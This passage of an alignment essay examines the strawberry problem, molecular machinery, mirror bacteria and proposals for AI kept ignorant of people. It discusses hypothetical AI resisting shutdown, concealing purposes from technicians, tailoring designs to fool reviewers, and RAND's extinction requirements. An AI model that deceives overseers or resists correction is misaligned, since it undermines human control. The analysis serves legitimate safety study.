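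That covers the raw materials but gives less guidance on how the job should end. Suppose the AI has filled the stadium with a thousand cell-placing machines. If it literally does nothing after serving the strawberries, the machines keep running, but switching them off would count as doing something else. Most people would want it to switch them off and wouldn't think this contradicted the instruction. They probably wouldn't want it to demolish the stadium to remove every trace of its work. People can judge such cases fairly easily, but a designer needs a rule that a strong search can't exploit. Researchers have tried to write one as a formal limit on side effects, but those attempts have their own difficulties.

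The critic who raised the boundary problem preferred the Wozniak test, in which a simple robot enters a random home and makes coffee with whatever is there. The reply was that this test is much easier, because the robot can be far less intelligent, people can understand and check everything it does, and a person could even steer it by remote control. The reply seems right if the question is whether strong optimization is dangerous, since people could have found a plan for making coffee themselves.

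Another critic argued that a well-aligned AI might fail the strawberry problem because it was well aligned. It would care about human life, and the task would require it to stand by while 1.8 people die every second, or about 1.1 million over a week-long job. Yudkowsky makes a related point about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot that may not let a human come to harm through inaction would never obey an order, including one to copy a strawberry, because some small chance of harm always remains.

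Soares has a partial answer in a footnote to his post. He wants people to aim the first AGI at simple, limited goals that end the immediate danger, and to leave the larger moral questions to some later process. On that view the strawberry problem tests whether builders can make a limited tool, and a benevolent agent that refuses the job is the wrong kind of system. But the test is still stricter than what Yudkowsky says he would settle for. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A system could meet that standard and fail the strawberry problem badly, so the critics are right that the test may be harder than the problem it stands for. (Few people would call a system that met his standard safe.)

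The same critic doubted that training would ever produce such a strange goal. He found it hard to imagine raising a person who cared about little except duplicating a strawberry, and thought it would be much easier to build an AI that fills the future with dogs, since some intelligent creatures already care about dogs. He also expected an AI trained to breed a single puppy to use the same thinking to breed another, and to protect itself so that it could. His doubts are a good reason to think that the strawberry problem is an odd model of alignment, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that an intelligent system won't stop after one task by default.

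Someone who puts a strawberry on a plate doesn't usually go on to secure the kitchen to make sure it stays there, because they have other things to do and the extra certainty isn't worth the trouble. So an intelligent agent can stop when a task is done, but we don't yet know whether training on hard engineering would produce the same restraint.

Soares expects it won't. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AIs in video games to follow English instructions, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one of its systems becomes able to master fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and its willingness to accept shutdown doesn't carry over. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, but nothing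 comparable pushes a system's goals towards the ones its builders wanted.

If that is correct, good behaviour on easy tasks tells us little about how a system would behave on the strawberry task. But Soares says that he is summarizing his position more than arguing for it, and he relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution. One commenter asked why an AI couldn't become superhuman at science well before it pursued goals coherently enough to avoid shutdown. The commenter compared this to mass and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level, even though industry learned to harness vast amounts of energy without becoming able to create matter in human-sized piles. The size of the gap between the two abilities matters a great deal for the strawberry problem, because a system that could design the biotechnology before it developed any strong tendency to protect its plans might do the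 job and stop.

### Could patience replace new technology?

The task may not need exotic technology. Researchers could start with genetically identical tissue and grow the fruits apart from any parent plant, in conditions as constant as possible. They could breed a simpler strawberry whose cells divide only when light falls on them, watch both fruits as they grow, and correct each difference as it appears. Biologists have grown tomato fruits from ovaries in culture, although strawberries would need their own long series of experiments.

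The corrections would have to come early. A strawberry of a hundred million cells takes about 27 rounds of doubling from a single cell. If one cell misses its division in the tenth round and then divides normally, the finished fruit will be about 130,000 cells short. Such random differences would arise all the time, so controlling the conditions and waiting wouldn't be enough. The researchers would need to observe and adjust individual cells inside a growing fruit, and a method for doing that might be as new as anything Yudkowsky had in mind.

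Still, the job might consist of thousands of fiddly problems, none of which requires an insight beyond human reach. Suppose a thousand people could finish it in a hundred years. An AI might then help by running experiments and building tools, while people chose what to try next and noticed when it got stuck. Each step would be small enough for someone to examine. But choosing what to try next takes a deep understanding of the work. If the AI can also make those choices, it no longer needs the people and has become the kind of planner that worries Yudkowsky. If it can't, the project moves about as fast as people can learn what the AI has found.

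A strong search also might not select a slow, safe method when one exists. A system scored on speed or certainty could pass over the hundred-year plan even if that plan would work. Its builders could restrict it to familiar laboratory techniques, but would then lose whatever it might have achieved by other means.

Even if all these objections hold, the strawberry problem is still a clear example of a physical goal that sounds harmless but barely constrains the method. A plan can involve far too many machines, resist interruption and keep checking its work forever without deceiving anyone. The example provides no evidence that such plans would be common among the successful ones, or that they would do large-scale damage. A stadium full of slow cell printers could do only limited harm, so the direct hazard depends heavily on what kind of machinery the search finds.

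## How dangerous is molecular machinery, and could it be built without people's help?

A molecular machine and the AI system that designs it can each be dangerous independently of the other. An AI with modest abilities and no goals of its own might help a chemist design a machine that then reproduces out of control in soil. That machine would be just as harmful if the chemist had designed it alone. In the strawberry problem, the strawberries are harmless, but the way the AI makes them is dangerous. A ban on dangerous products would help only in the first case.

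The direct hazard claim depends partly on whether anyone can build machines from individual molecules, how much harm such machines could do, and whether building them requires the help of people who could refuse.

### Drexler's arms and Smalley's fingers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines of this sort in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the details in *Nanosystems* (1992). In his method, called mechanosynthesis, tiny mechanical arms would hold one reactive molecule at a time and press it against a chosen spot, whereas chemists usually mix their ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. By his calculations, an arm of about four million atoms could make a million placements a second, and a factory full of such arms could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. If a one-kilogram factory built a copy of itself in that time, and every factory kept doing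 the same, there would be a thousand tonnes of factories in less than six hours, provided somebody kept them supplied with material and power.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs (football-shaped carbon molecules), objected in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling every atom near it, perhaps a dozen, and that there is no room for that many arms because the arms are also made of atoms. He also expected atoms to stick to an arm when it should release them. In a published exchange two years later, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such "fingers", and pointed out that ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in every cell, work without them. Smalley answered that ribosomes need water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. The blog post *grey goo is unlikely*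 mentions the complaint that Smalley had invented an unworkable approach and then argued against it.

Stickiness did prove to be a problem. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) reviewed the work of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. Its first aim was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In one simulation, a tool with germanium atoms at the joint left the carbon on the surface only one time in five, and a version with silicon never did. The group later reported that the germanium tool always worked in a more advanced simulation, but titotal found this hard to believe.

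Only one team of experimenters joined the project. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. Diamond is so hard that researchers have to move a damaged microscope tip to another material to repair it, then move it back. His group switched to silicon. The collaboration had hoped to reach the third of its four stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. titotal called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that it would take at least another 60 years at the current rate, if it ever succeeded.

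### Eighteen carbon atoms

That verdict now needs some revision. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a researcher in the field, dates the last of the old diamond papers to 2011 but also announces new tools for work on silicon. In 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies released two preprints describing what such tools can do. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both.

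A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a surface. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) instead stood tall molecules on a surface and moved a flat silicon chip above them, using each molecule as a tip. Each molecule held a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The team removed the iodine, switched off the voltage and moved the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to it. When they pulled the chip away, the bond between the carbon and a germanium atom in the molecule usually broke, leaving the carbon on the chip. They did all this at four degrees above absolute zero.

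The team placed the first pair of carbon atoms where they wanted in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They drew an X with nine pairs, and made chains of four atoms by adding second pairs to earlier ones. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the pattern without an error. If every transfer had a 93% chance of success, roughly one in a thousand runs of a hundred transfers would be free of errors.

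The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on the choice of tool. The team first used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon and got the intended result only 40–60% of the time, which limited them to about five deliberate steps. By their calculation, the bond that should break is almost as strong as the bond that should hold. Sometimes the molecule also pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. To make use of this effect, the team replaced the germanium with carbon, which binds more tightly, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts, though that result is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2%. The team could remove about ten atoms in sequence and pick up some stray atoms left by mistakes.

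These results make Moriarty's remark to titotal, that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, out of date if a four-atom chain counts as one. They also weaken the general form of Smalley's objection, since the atoms do come off the tool. But they come from a company reporting on its own work, and they are a very long way from a factory. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest self-contained replicator would have about 70 million atoms. A machine placing single atoms could fail only about once in a hundred million placements to have an even chance of making one without an error. Good error correction would relax that requirement, and a sound design might tolerate some misplaced atoms, but nobody has yet shown either at anything like this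 scale.

### How fast could replicators spread?

"Ecophagy" means eating the environment. The danger, popularly called grey goo, is that machines could turn living things into more copies of themselves. Freitas wanted to know how quickly this could happen and whether anyone would notice in time.

He first considered growth alone. If one replicator copies itself in about 100 seconds and food is always within reach, its descendants could use up all the carbon in living things in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. Travel would slow them down, and machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the planet.

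Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumed that each kilogram of new machinery releases about 100 megajoules, and he put the mass of all living things at about five trillion tonnes. If the swarm doubles too quickly near the end, its heat destroys the biomass it feeds on. He calculated that the process would take about 20 months if warming were held to about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect. But his figure appears to cover only the final doubling. By his own rule, the heat-limited period lasts about twice as long as that doubling, so completion would take more than three years.

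The answer depends heavily on efficiency. Drexler suggested that the best possible processes might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and he expected early machines to be no more efficient than enzymes. A shortage of materials could also slow copying. The designs he examined contain far more sulphur than living things do, which could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. *grey goo is unlikely* makes a similar point about rare materials in general and notes that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

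Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined would allow early detection by anyone watching for it. That is reassuring about machines that eat everything, but less so about machines that kill people in other ways. In one of his examples, heat doesn't begin to limit growth until the swarm weighs about 50 million tonnes, or roughly six kilograms for every person alive today. A much smaller quantity of something poisonous or infectious might never produce noticeable heat.

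Detection also helps only if there is a way to respond. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle wrote that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They opposed a ban on research because they expected it to fail, and to slow the responsible groups working on defences more than anyone else. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted such research abandoned, thought a worldwide defence made of tiny machines would itself be too dangerous to use.

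Useful manufacturing may not need free-living replicators, as Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). A factory can increase production rapidly even if none of its machines can move about, live on natural materials or evolve. A desktop factory that runs on purified chemicals and mains electricity is no more likely than a printer to spread in the wild. In a newspaper article about the paper, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler added that systems that don't replicate are also simpler and more efficient, and complained that fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from serious matters such as strategic competition. Phoenix and Drexler worried more about weapons than about runaway replicators, because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding.

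Phoenix and Drexler's argument works well for a system asked to make goods, because a search that scores designs on cost would favor a factory that can't move. But it doesn't cover tasks that require acting everywhere at once. Melting every GPU in the world, Yudkowsky's example, would need machines that travel, find their own power and survive outdoors, which are the abilities Phoenix and Drexler would leave out. How dangerous the machinery has to be therefore depends heavily on the goal.

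### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are a more pressing example than diamond machinery. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists do make mirror-image molecules, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which is useful in a drug.

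In December 2024, Kate Adamala, who had worked towards making mirror cells, and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* called *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems often recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. The scientists thought such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could be confident of containing it after a release. They estimated that making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless convincing evidence of safety appeared.

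Scientists and policymakers then met to discuss the warning, including at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. These recommendations don't bind any laboratory. Much of the argument since has been about how early to stop the research, because mirror-image molecules that aren't part of a living cell have medical uses and can't reproduce.

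Freitas's limits on grey goo offer little reassurance about mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium could be dangerous if it found enough food and avoided most of what normally kills bacteria, even without eating everything or growing faster than natural bacteria. The danger is uncertain because no one can test a mirror bacterium without making it, and some of its food would have the wrong handedness. But the case for it is based on known biology, whereas the case for grey goo relies on machines that nobody knows how to build.

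Mirror life also shows how a harmless goal could lead to a harmful product. Drug companies grow bacteria in large tanks, and a virus can wipe out a batch. Suppose somebody asks a design system for a bacterium that no virus can infect. A mirror bacterium would score very well, because natural viruses can't use its machinery. That resistance would also make it dangerous if it escaped. The system wouldn't have to mislead anyone, and its customers might be happy with the design.

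This is some of the best evidence for direct hazard, but it is limited because a design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it. The scientists who could have built the organism recognised the danger about a decade before anyone was likely to succeed, and they recommended against building it.

### Experiments, staff and supplies

An AI whose search favours plans that produce a new kind of molecular machine has to learn how the machine's parts behave. Physicists know the relevant laws extremely well but can't solve the equations exactly for a large machine, so they use approximations and check them against experiments. titotal notes that good simulations can take days or weeks, even on a supercomputer. Laboratory work adds time for deliveries, sample preparation, repairs, and working out what went wrong last time. It can also run into obstacles that years of theory hadn't revealed,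 such as Moriarty's blurred images of diamond.

Circuit boards often work the first time somebody builds them because other people have already tested the components thoroughly, so their success doesn't show that a clever enough designer can skip the experiments. Molecular machinery has no comparable catalogue of tested components, although the success rates that Cowie and colleagues measured could be the first few entries in one. Drexler has argued that engineers cope with incomplete knowledge by leaving safety margins. Bridge builders do this, but they still need a measured strength for the steel.

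When a critic made this sort of case, Yudkowsky replied that people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nothing like a superintelligence, did it well for a great many proteins. This is a fair warning against calling a problem impossible because simulation seems to need too much computation. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over the previous half-century. It removed the need for many later experiments by using the results of earlier ones, and no such collection exists for artificial molecular machines.

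Even so, experiments wouldn't slow a strong system by a fixed amount. A hypothetical project might need 40 weeks of thinking and 60 week-long experiments, run one after another. If an AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes 60 weeks. If it also chooses experiments so well that it needs only a tenth of them, the project takes six weeks. Running all 60 experiments, ten at a time, in a large enough laboratory would also take six weeks. We therefore can't conclude much about how long a project would take from the speed of thought alone.

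Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, discussed this with titotal in the comments on the critique. He agreed that ordinary human research probably wouldn't produce Drexler's machines within our lifetimes, but he was interested in whether a million superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them could do it in a few years. His "wild guess" was about 50% for some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% for one made of diamond-like material. titotal doubted it, because laboratories staffed by people work at a human pace and a fully automated laboratory would take people years to build. Kokotajlo thought that people could do physical work for the AI without slowing it to their pace, and that building the laboratory might take less than a year. He acknowledged that neither of them had a calculation to support their estimates.

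They disagreed more about how long molecular machinery would take to build, and who would have to help, than about what is possible. titotal put the chance at above 95% that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria and viruses could exist in some material.

titotal also asked why nobody in the obedient nation would tip anyone off. If the AIs could control people's minds well enough to prevent that, he asked, why would they need nanotechnology? That is a good question about a secret plot, but people don't need to be under mind control to keep working. They might work for a government or employer that they trust, on a project they believe in. Kokotajlo hadn't claimed that the work would be secret either, though he thought secrecy would make it harder.

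### What would an AI need from people?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or gases that heat the planet. They thought extinction would be extremely hard to achieve but didn't rule it out. Humans are numerous and widely spread, and even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave around 800,000 alive.

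They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective that involves causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep running once people are no longer there to maintain it

The requirement for persuasion and concealment supports the view that most of the danger depends on manipulating people. A system that couldn't deceive anyone would lack an ability that RAND's researchers considered necessary. The last requirement also gives an AI a practical reason to keep people around. Advanced chips come from factories that depend on thousands of specialists and suppliers, and an AI that destroyed this supply chain would soon run out of replacement chips.

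But extinction is a very high standard. An AI could kill millions of people without being able to survive on its own afterwards, and a system that only finds a harmful design needn't plan for its own survival. RAND's scenarios also don't include molecular machinery, for which the list might be different. The need for persuasion is partly a result of how people do laboratory work now. An AI has to persuade someone only when no machine can do the job and no one would do it willingly.

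Laboratory skill is one thing people contribute, and it is hard to learn from a screen. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

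So few people in either group succeeded that the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. The trial is still useful evidence that good instructions don't turn a beginner into a competent technician in a few weeks.

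### When an honest order is enough

An AI doesn't have to work through beginners. It could use robots or hire experts.

Robots already do some of the work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting OpenAI's model GPT-5 to one of Ginkgo's automated laboratories. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, using each round's results to choose the next mixtures. It reduced the cost of production by 40%. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. The task also suited automation well because it repeated the same measurement thousands of times on liquids that standard equipment can handle.

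Robots have had more trouble with unfamiliar materials. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes and robots carrying them out. Other chemists re-examined the results and argued that none of the compounds was new, partly because the automatic analysis had misinterpreted the measurements. A system that designs new machinery has to identify correctly what it has made, so mistakes like this would be a serious handicap, though it seems that better software could fix them.

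Contract laboratories and companies that make molecules to order can do jobs that robots can't. Customers pay them to run a test or supply a material, and they often don't need to know what it is for. Companies that sell DNA commonly screen orders for known dangers, but screening is less useful against a hazard that nobody has described yet.

In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, from *AGI Ruin*, the AI orders molecules over the internet and then bribes or persuades someone to mix them. The helper doesn't know they are dealing with an AI. So even the standard story of a purely technical catastrophe relies on influencing a person at one step. But a contract laboratory might mix the molecules for its normal fee, so the AI would need a gullible helper only if the work would make an ordinary one suspicious.

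Such an order is manipulative if the system leaves out the purpose because it predicts that a technician would refuse if she knew it, even if every sentence in the order is true. If the system leaves out the purpose because order forms have no field for it, the technician is just as ignorant, but the system isn't using her ignorance to achieve anything. A third system might explain everything it knows, and she might gladly help because neither of them has noticed the danger.

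The last case has happened without any AI. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as safe coolants for refrigerators, and they were much less poisonous than the gases they replaced. Companies made and sold them openly for more than 40 years before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Until then, any of the thousands of people whose work was needed could have refused to do it, but they had no reason to.

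The need for people's help therefore gives only limited protection. It slows the work and gives people a chance to notice a problem, as the mirror-life scientists did. It stops a dangerous project only if the people involved learn enough to object before the product leaves the laboratory.

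## Can a system be good at engineering and ignorant of people?

A system can't plan around a technician's objections if it has no information about technicians. Several alignment researchers have therefore proposed AI that is very good at engineering but has little or no information about people. The heating program shows why this might work. Falsifying the thermometers lowers the predicted bill only if the program's simulation includes tenants who read them and ask for heat. Without simulated tenants, the search doesn't select that plan, even though nobody has forbidden it.

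### What the proposals would withhold

The entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes one version of such a system. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks one after another for a user. A behaviorist genie may model minds only in ways on an approved list. According to Arbital, the name refers to psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

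The restriction covers minds in general, including the AI's own. An AI that didn't understand its programmers would find it harder to manipulate them. It would also be less likely to commit "mindcrime" by simulating a person in such detail that the simulated person could suffer. Knowing little about its own mind would make self-improvement harder. It could still understand materials and machines extremely well, and that might be enough for a pivotal act.

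There are two broad ways to build such a system. One is to have the AI check every model it makes and replace any model of a mind with one from the approved list. This requires a reliable way to detect when the AI is modelling a human, even when it is modelling something that humans have partly affected, which includes much of what engineers work with. For example, an office's temperature drops whenever somebody opens a window, so a program that predicts the temperature well has learned something about when tenants find the air stuffy.

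The other way is to build an AI that can't improve itself, using algorithms that people understand, and have human monitors approve each new subject it takes up. They would never approve the psychology of programmers. Arbital warns that this takes constant vigilance, since the AI might try to open a new subject involving people every second. Neither approach suits modern neural networks well, because nobody chose their abilities one by one and nobody can list all the models they contain.

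Keeping an AI ignorant of people would severely limit its usefulness. It couldn't help its users work out what people value, which rules out several obvious ways of making progress on alignment. Its builders would still need to solve most of the problem of making it accept correction. A commenter on the entry thought it would be "shocking" if anyone gave up so much usefulness for safety, and argued that an AI which is safe only until it starts thinking about people must have something deeply wrong with it, which would probably cause trouble in another way.

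That second objection is strong if the AI would manipulate people but doesn't know how. It is weaker for the heating program, which would falsify thermometer readings only to lower the bill, not to harm tenants. But the commenter is right that whatever made the program indifferent to tenants is still there.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, make a broader case for caution about giving AI systems models of people. Most alignment methods deliberately teach a system how people judge things, so that it can learn what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this may make the system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI has designed a public transport system for a new city, and the design looks good to reviewers. If the AI has no model of the reviewers, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it does have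 one, their approval is weaker evidence, because the AI may have designed the system partly to appeal to them.

A system that learns what reviewers look for can make their approval much weaker evidence that a design is good, even if its designs get no worse. Suppose 20 of every 100 designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They pass 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the designs that pass are good. If the system learns what reviewers look for and 60% of its bad designs get through, reviewers pass 48 bad designs along with the 18 good ones, and only 27% of the designs that pass are good.

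Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. They admit that ignorance doesn't remove the problem entirely. If engineers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they will eventually keep a version whose flaws they can't see. But this selection happens only once per version of the system, so Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to be much weaker than selection during training.

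They also worry about programming mistakes, which they think could do more harm in a system that knows what people care about. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019, while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write almost nothing else. The same bug could not have produced that result without the information in those ratings.

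The main drawback, again, is that the system would be less useful. The designer of a transport system needs to know where people live, when they travel and how far they will walk. Somebody would have to turn all this into a fixed specification before giving the system the problem. Even puzzles can reveal something about the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant also consider what would happen if a system without human models solved atomically precise manufacturing. Giving people access to this technology wouldn't obviously lead to a future they wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim their arguments are decisive, but they recommend deciding early whether to use human models, because a system that has them needs very good ones.

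In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger describes STEM AI, a plan to train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its builders would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger hopes such a model would be much less able to trick people. He doesn't think the sandbox is enough, because a model that reasons only about the sandbox could still create other models that reason about the outside world. He considers the narrow range of uses one of the plan's biggest weaknesses, although progress in protein folding or nanotechnology could be very valuable.

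Ignorance of people might make those transparency tools more useful. If a system is allowed to think about people, a monitor has to distinguish thoughts about serving them from thoughts about manipulating them, and the two may look very similar. Distinguishing thoughts about people from thoughts about physics is probably easier. But people often supervise a system by commenting on its reasoning, and those comments reveal a lot about the people who write them. The builders can keep that information out by scoring only the final designs, but then they lose a chance to correct bad reasoning.

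### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky used a comparison with cars to argue that this kind of ignorance won't last. He told Ngo that the patterns gradient descent finds for driving red cars would be very close to the patterns for driving blue ones. In his view, builders might make a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, but not one that drives red cars excellently and is unable to drive blue ones. As evidence, he pointed out that humans design cars without having evolved a "Car Design Cortex".

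The comparison makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it is. A car's colour doesn't affect how anyone drives it, while molecules and people differ in almost every way that matters to a planner. People, unlike molecules, can change their behaviour when they guess what the planner wants. Yudkowsky thinks designing molecules and manipulating people both involve searching for actions that lead to an outcome. If he is right, a superb designer of nanosystems would already have the planning ability it needs to manipulate people and would lack only the facts about them. It would probably learn those facts, as a good taxi driver who moves to a new city learns the streets.

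Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with specialized learning abilities and no general one. He doubted it because humans do many useful things that no animal does, such as smelting iron, though some of these might have helped animals survive. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default" about a pure nanosystem designer, explaining that it would involve many subproblems he didn't know how to solve and that there were easier ways to get an AI that builds nanotechnology. He also called a narrow nanoengineer made of shallow patterns "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get".

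He was less opposed to keeping a system ignorant than the example of the cars suggests. Early in the conversation, he said he expected the first alignment method that anyone could use, if there ever was one, to be 98% avoiding dangerous topics that the task doesn't need. The other 2% would be thinking about a dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone. Withholding knowledge of people fits easily into the 98%. His objection was that withholding it takes deliberate work, which he didn't expect people to finish in time.

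Ngo replied that humans are a poor guide because of how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive and compete with each other, whereas an AI could spend its training on mathematics or science. Genes also carry very little of what a person needs to know, so every generation has to learn almost everything again, which favors general learners. Yudkowsky accepted both points. Ngo then argued that evolution had hardly optimized human brains for science, so it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will always overestimate the gap.

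Ngo answered that people also have the opposite bias, tending to lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any thinking creature can both see and hear. Neither bias settles how closely related engineering and manipulation are, since nobody in 2021 understood how either ability works.

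Ngo proposed testing how much extra reward a nanosystem designer would get from modelling people. Yudkowsky objected with his point about handaxes and nuclear reactors. Ngo replied that this point applies only to creatures that must learn new goals in every generation. A neural network doesn't have this limit, because its builders can copy everything it has learned. They then moved on, although Ngo's reply deserved more discussion.

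Yudkowsky's account of human evolution also helps Ngo more than either of them noticed. In that account, competition over handaxes may have started the growth of intelligence, and then humans came under strong pressure to outwit each other. They became good at modelling other people, turned that ability on themselves, and so gained much of their general intelligence. Skill with people therefore came before nuclear engineering. This is some evidence that training in manipulation can produce engineers, but the spillover claim requires evidence that training in engineering can produce manipulators. Training without other minds would leave out this social step. A system trained that way might still become generally intelligent by another route, so this weakens the evidence from evolution without showing that spillover won't happen.

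The result of Ngo's test probably depends on who or what gives the reward. If a physics simulator scores the designs, a system gains almost nothing from knowing about people, except perhaps a better guess at where the simulator's programmers made mistakes. But learning about people helps from the start if engineers score the designs, because the system can then match their tastes.

### How far narrow tools have gone

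In 2021 Yudkowsky said that if building nanofactories were no different in kind from protein folding, people could maybe do it safely with an AlphaFold 3, but he didn't believe the two problems were that similar. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it can't manipulate anyone. So far both sides can cite it as evidence. The program became much more useful without learning anything about people, but it only predicts structures, and someone else has to decide what to build.

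Other researchers have since used AlphaFold 2 to design proteins. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues published in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. It starts with a random sequence and keeps changing it to increase AlphaFold 2's confidence that the protein will bind. A search like this can find sequences that score well but don't bind, so BindCraft checks its candidates with a version of AlphaFold that wasn't used in the search. This is the kind of independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, though software carries it out. Between 10% and 100% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory, depending on the target.

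BindCraft is a real but narrow case of strong optimization. It finds proteins that people could not have written down, and it needs no information about people to do so. It also supports one of Yudkowsky's warnings to Ngo, that a system which only considers hypothetical problems can be very close to one that acts on real ones, because a fairly small amount of extra software turned AlphaFold 2, a predictor, into the core of an optimizer.

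Some narrow models can design things that reproduce. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using models trained on DNA to write whole genomes for small viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 gave working viruses. People chose an existing virus as the starting point, gave the models extra training on its relatives, screened the results and did the laboratory work. But the models had not learned from human language, which is evidence that an AI can design something that copies itself without understanding people. This is less reassuring about the direct hazard, because a more dangerous design would not require training on human language either.

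Narrow tools for non-living matter are also improving. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules. Models trained on such data can estimate the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than those calculations can. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, said its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test involving unfamiliar proteins and drug-like molecules. The company kept the system private, so outsiders can't easily check that figure.

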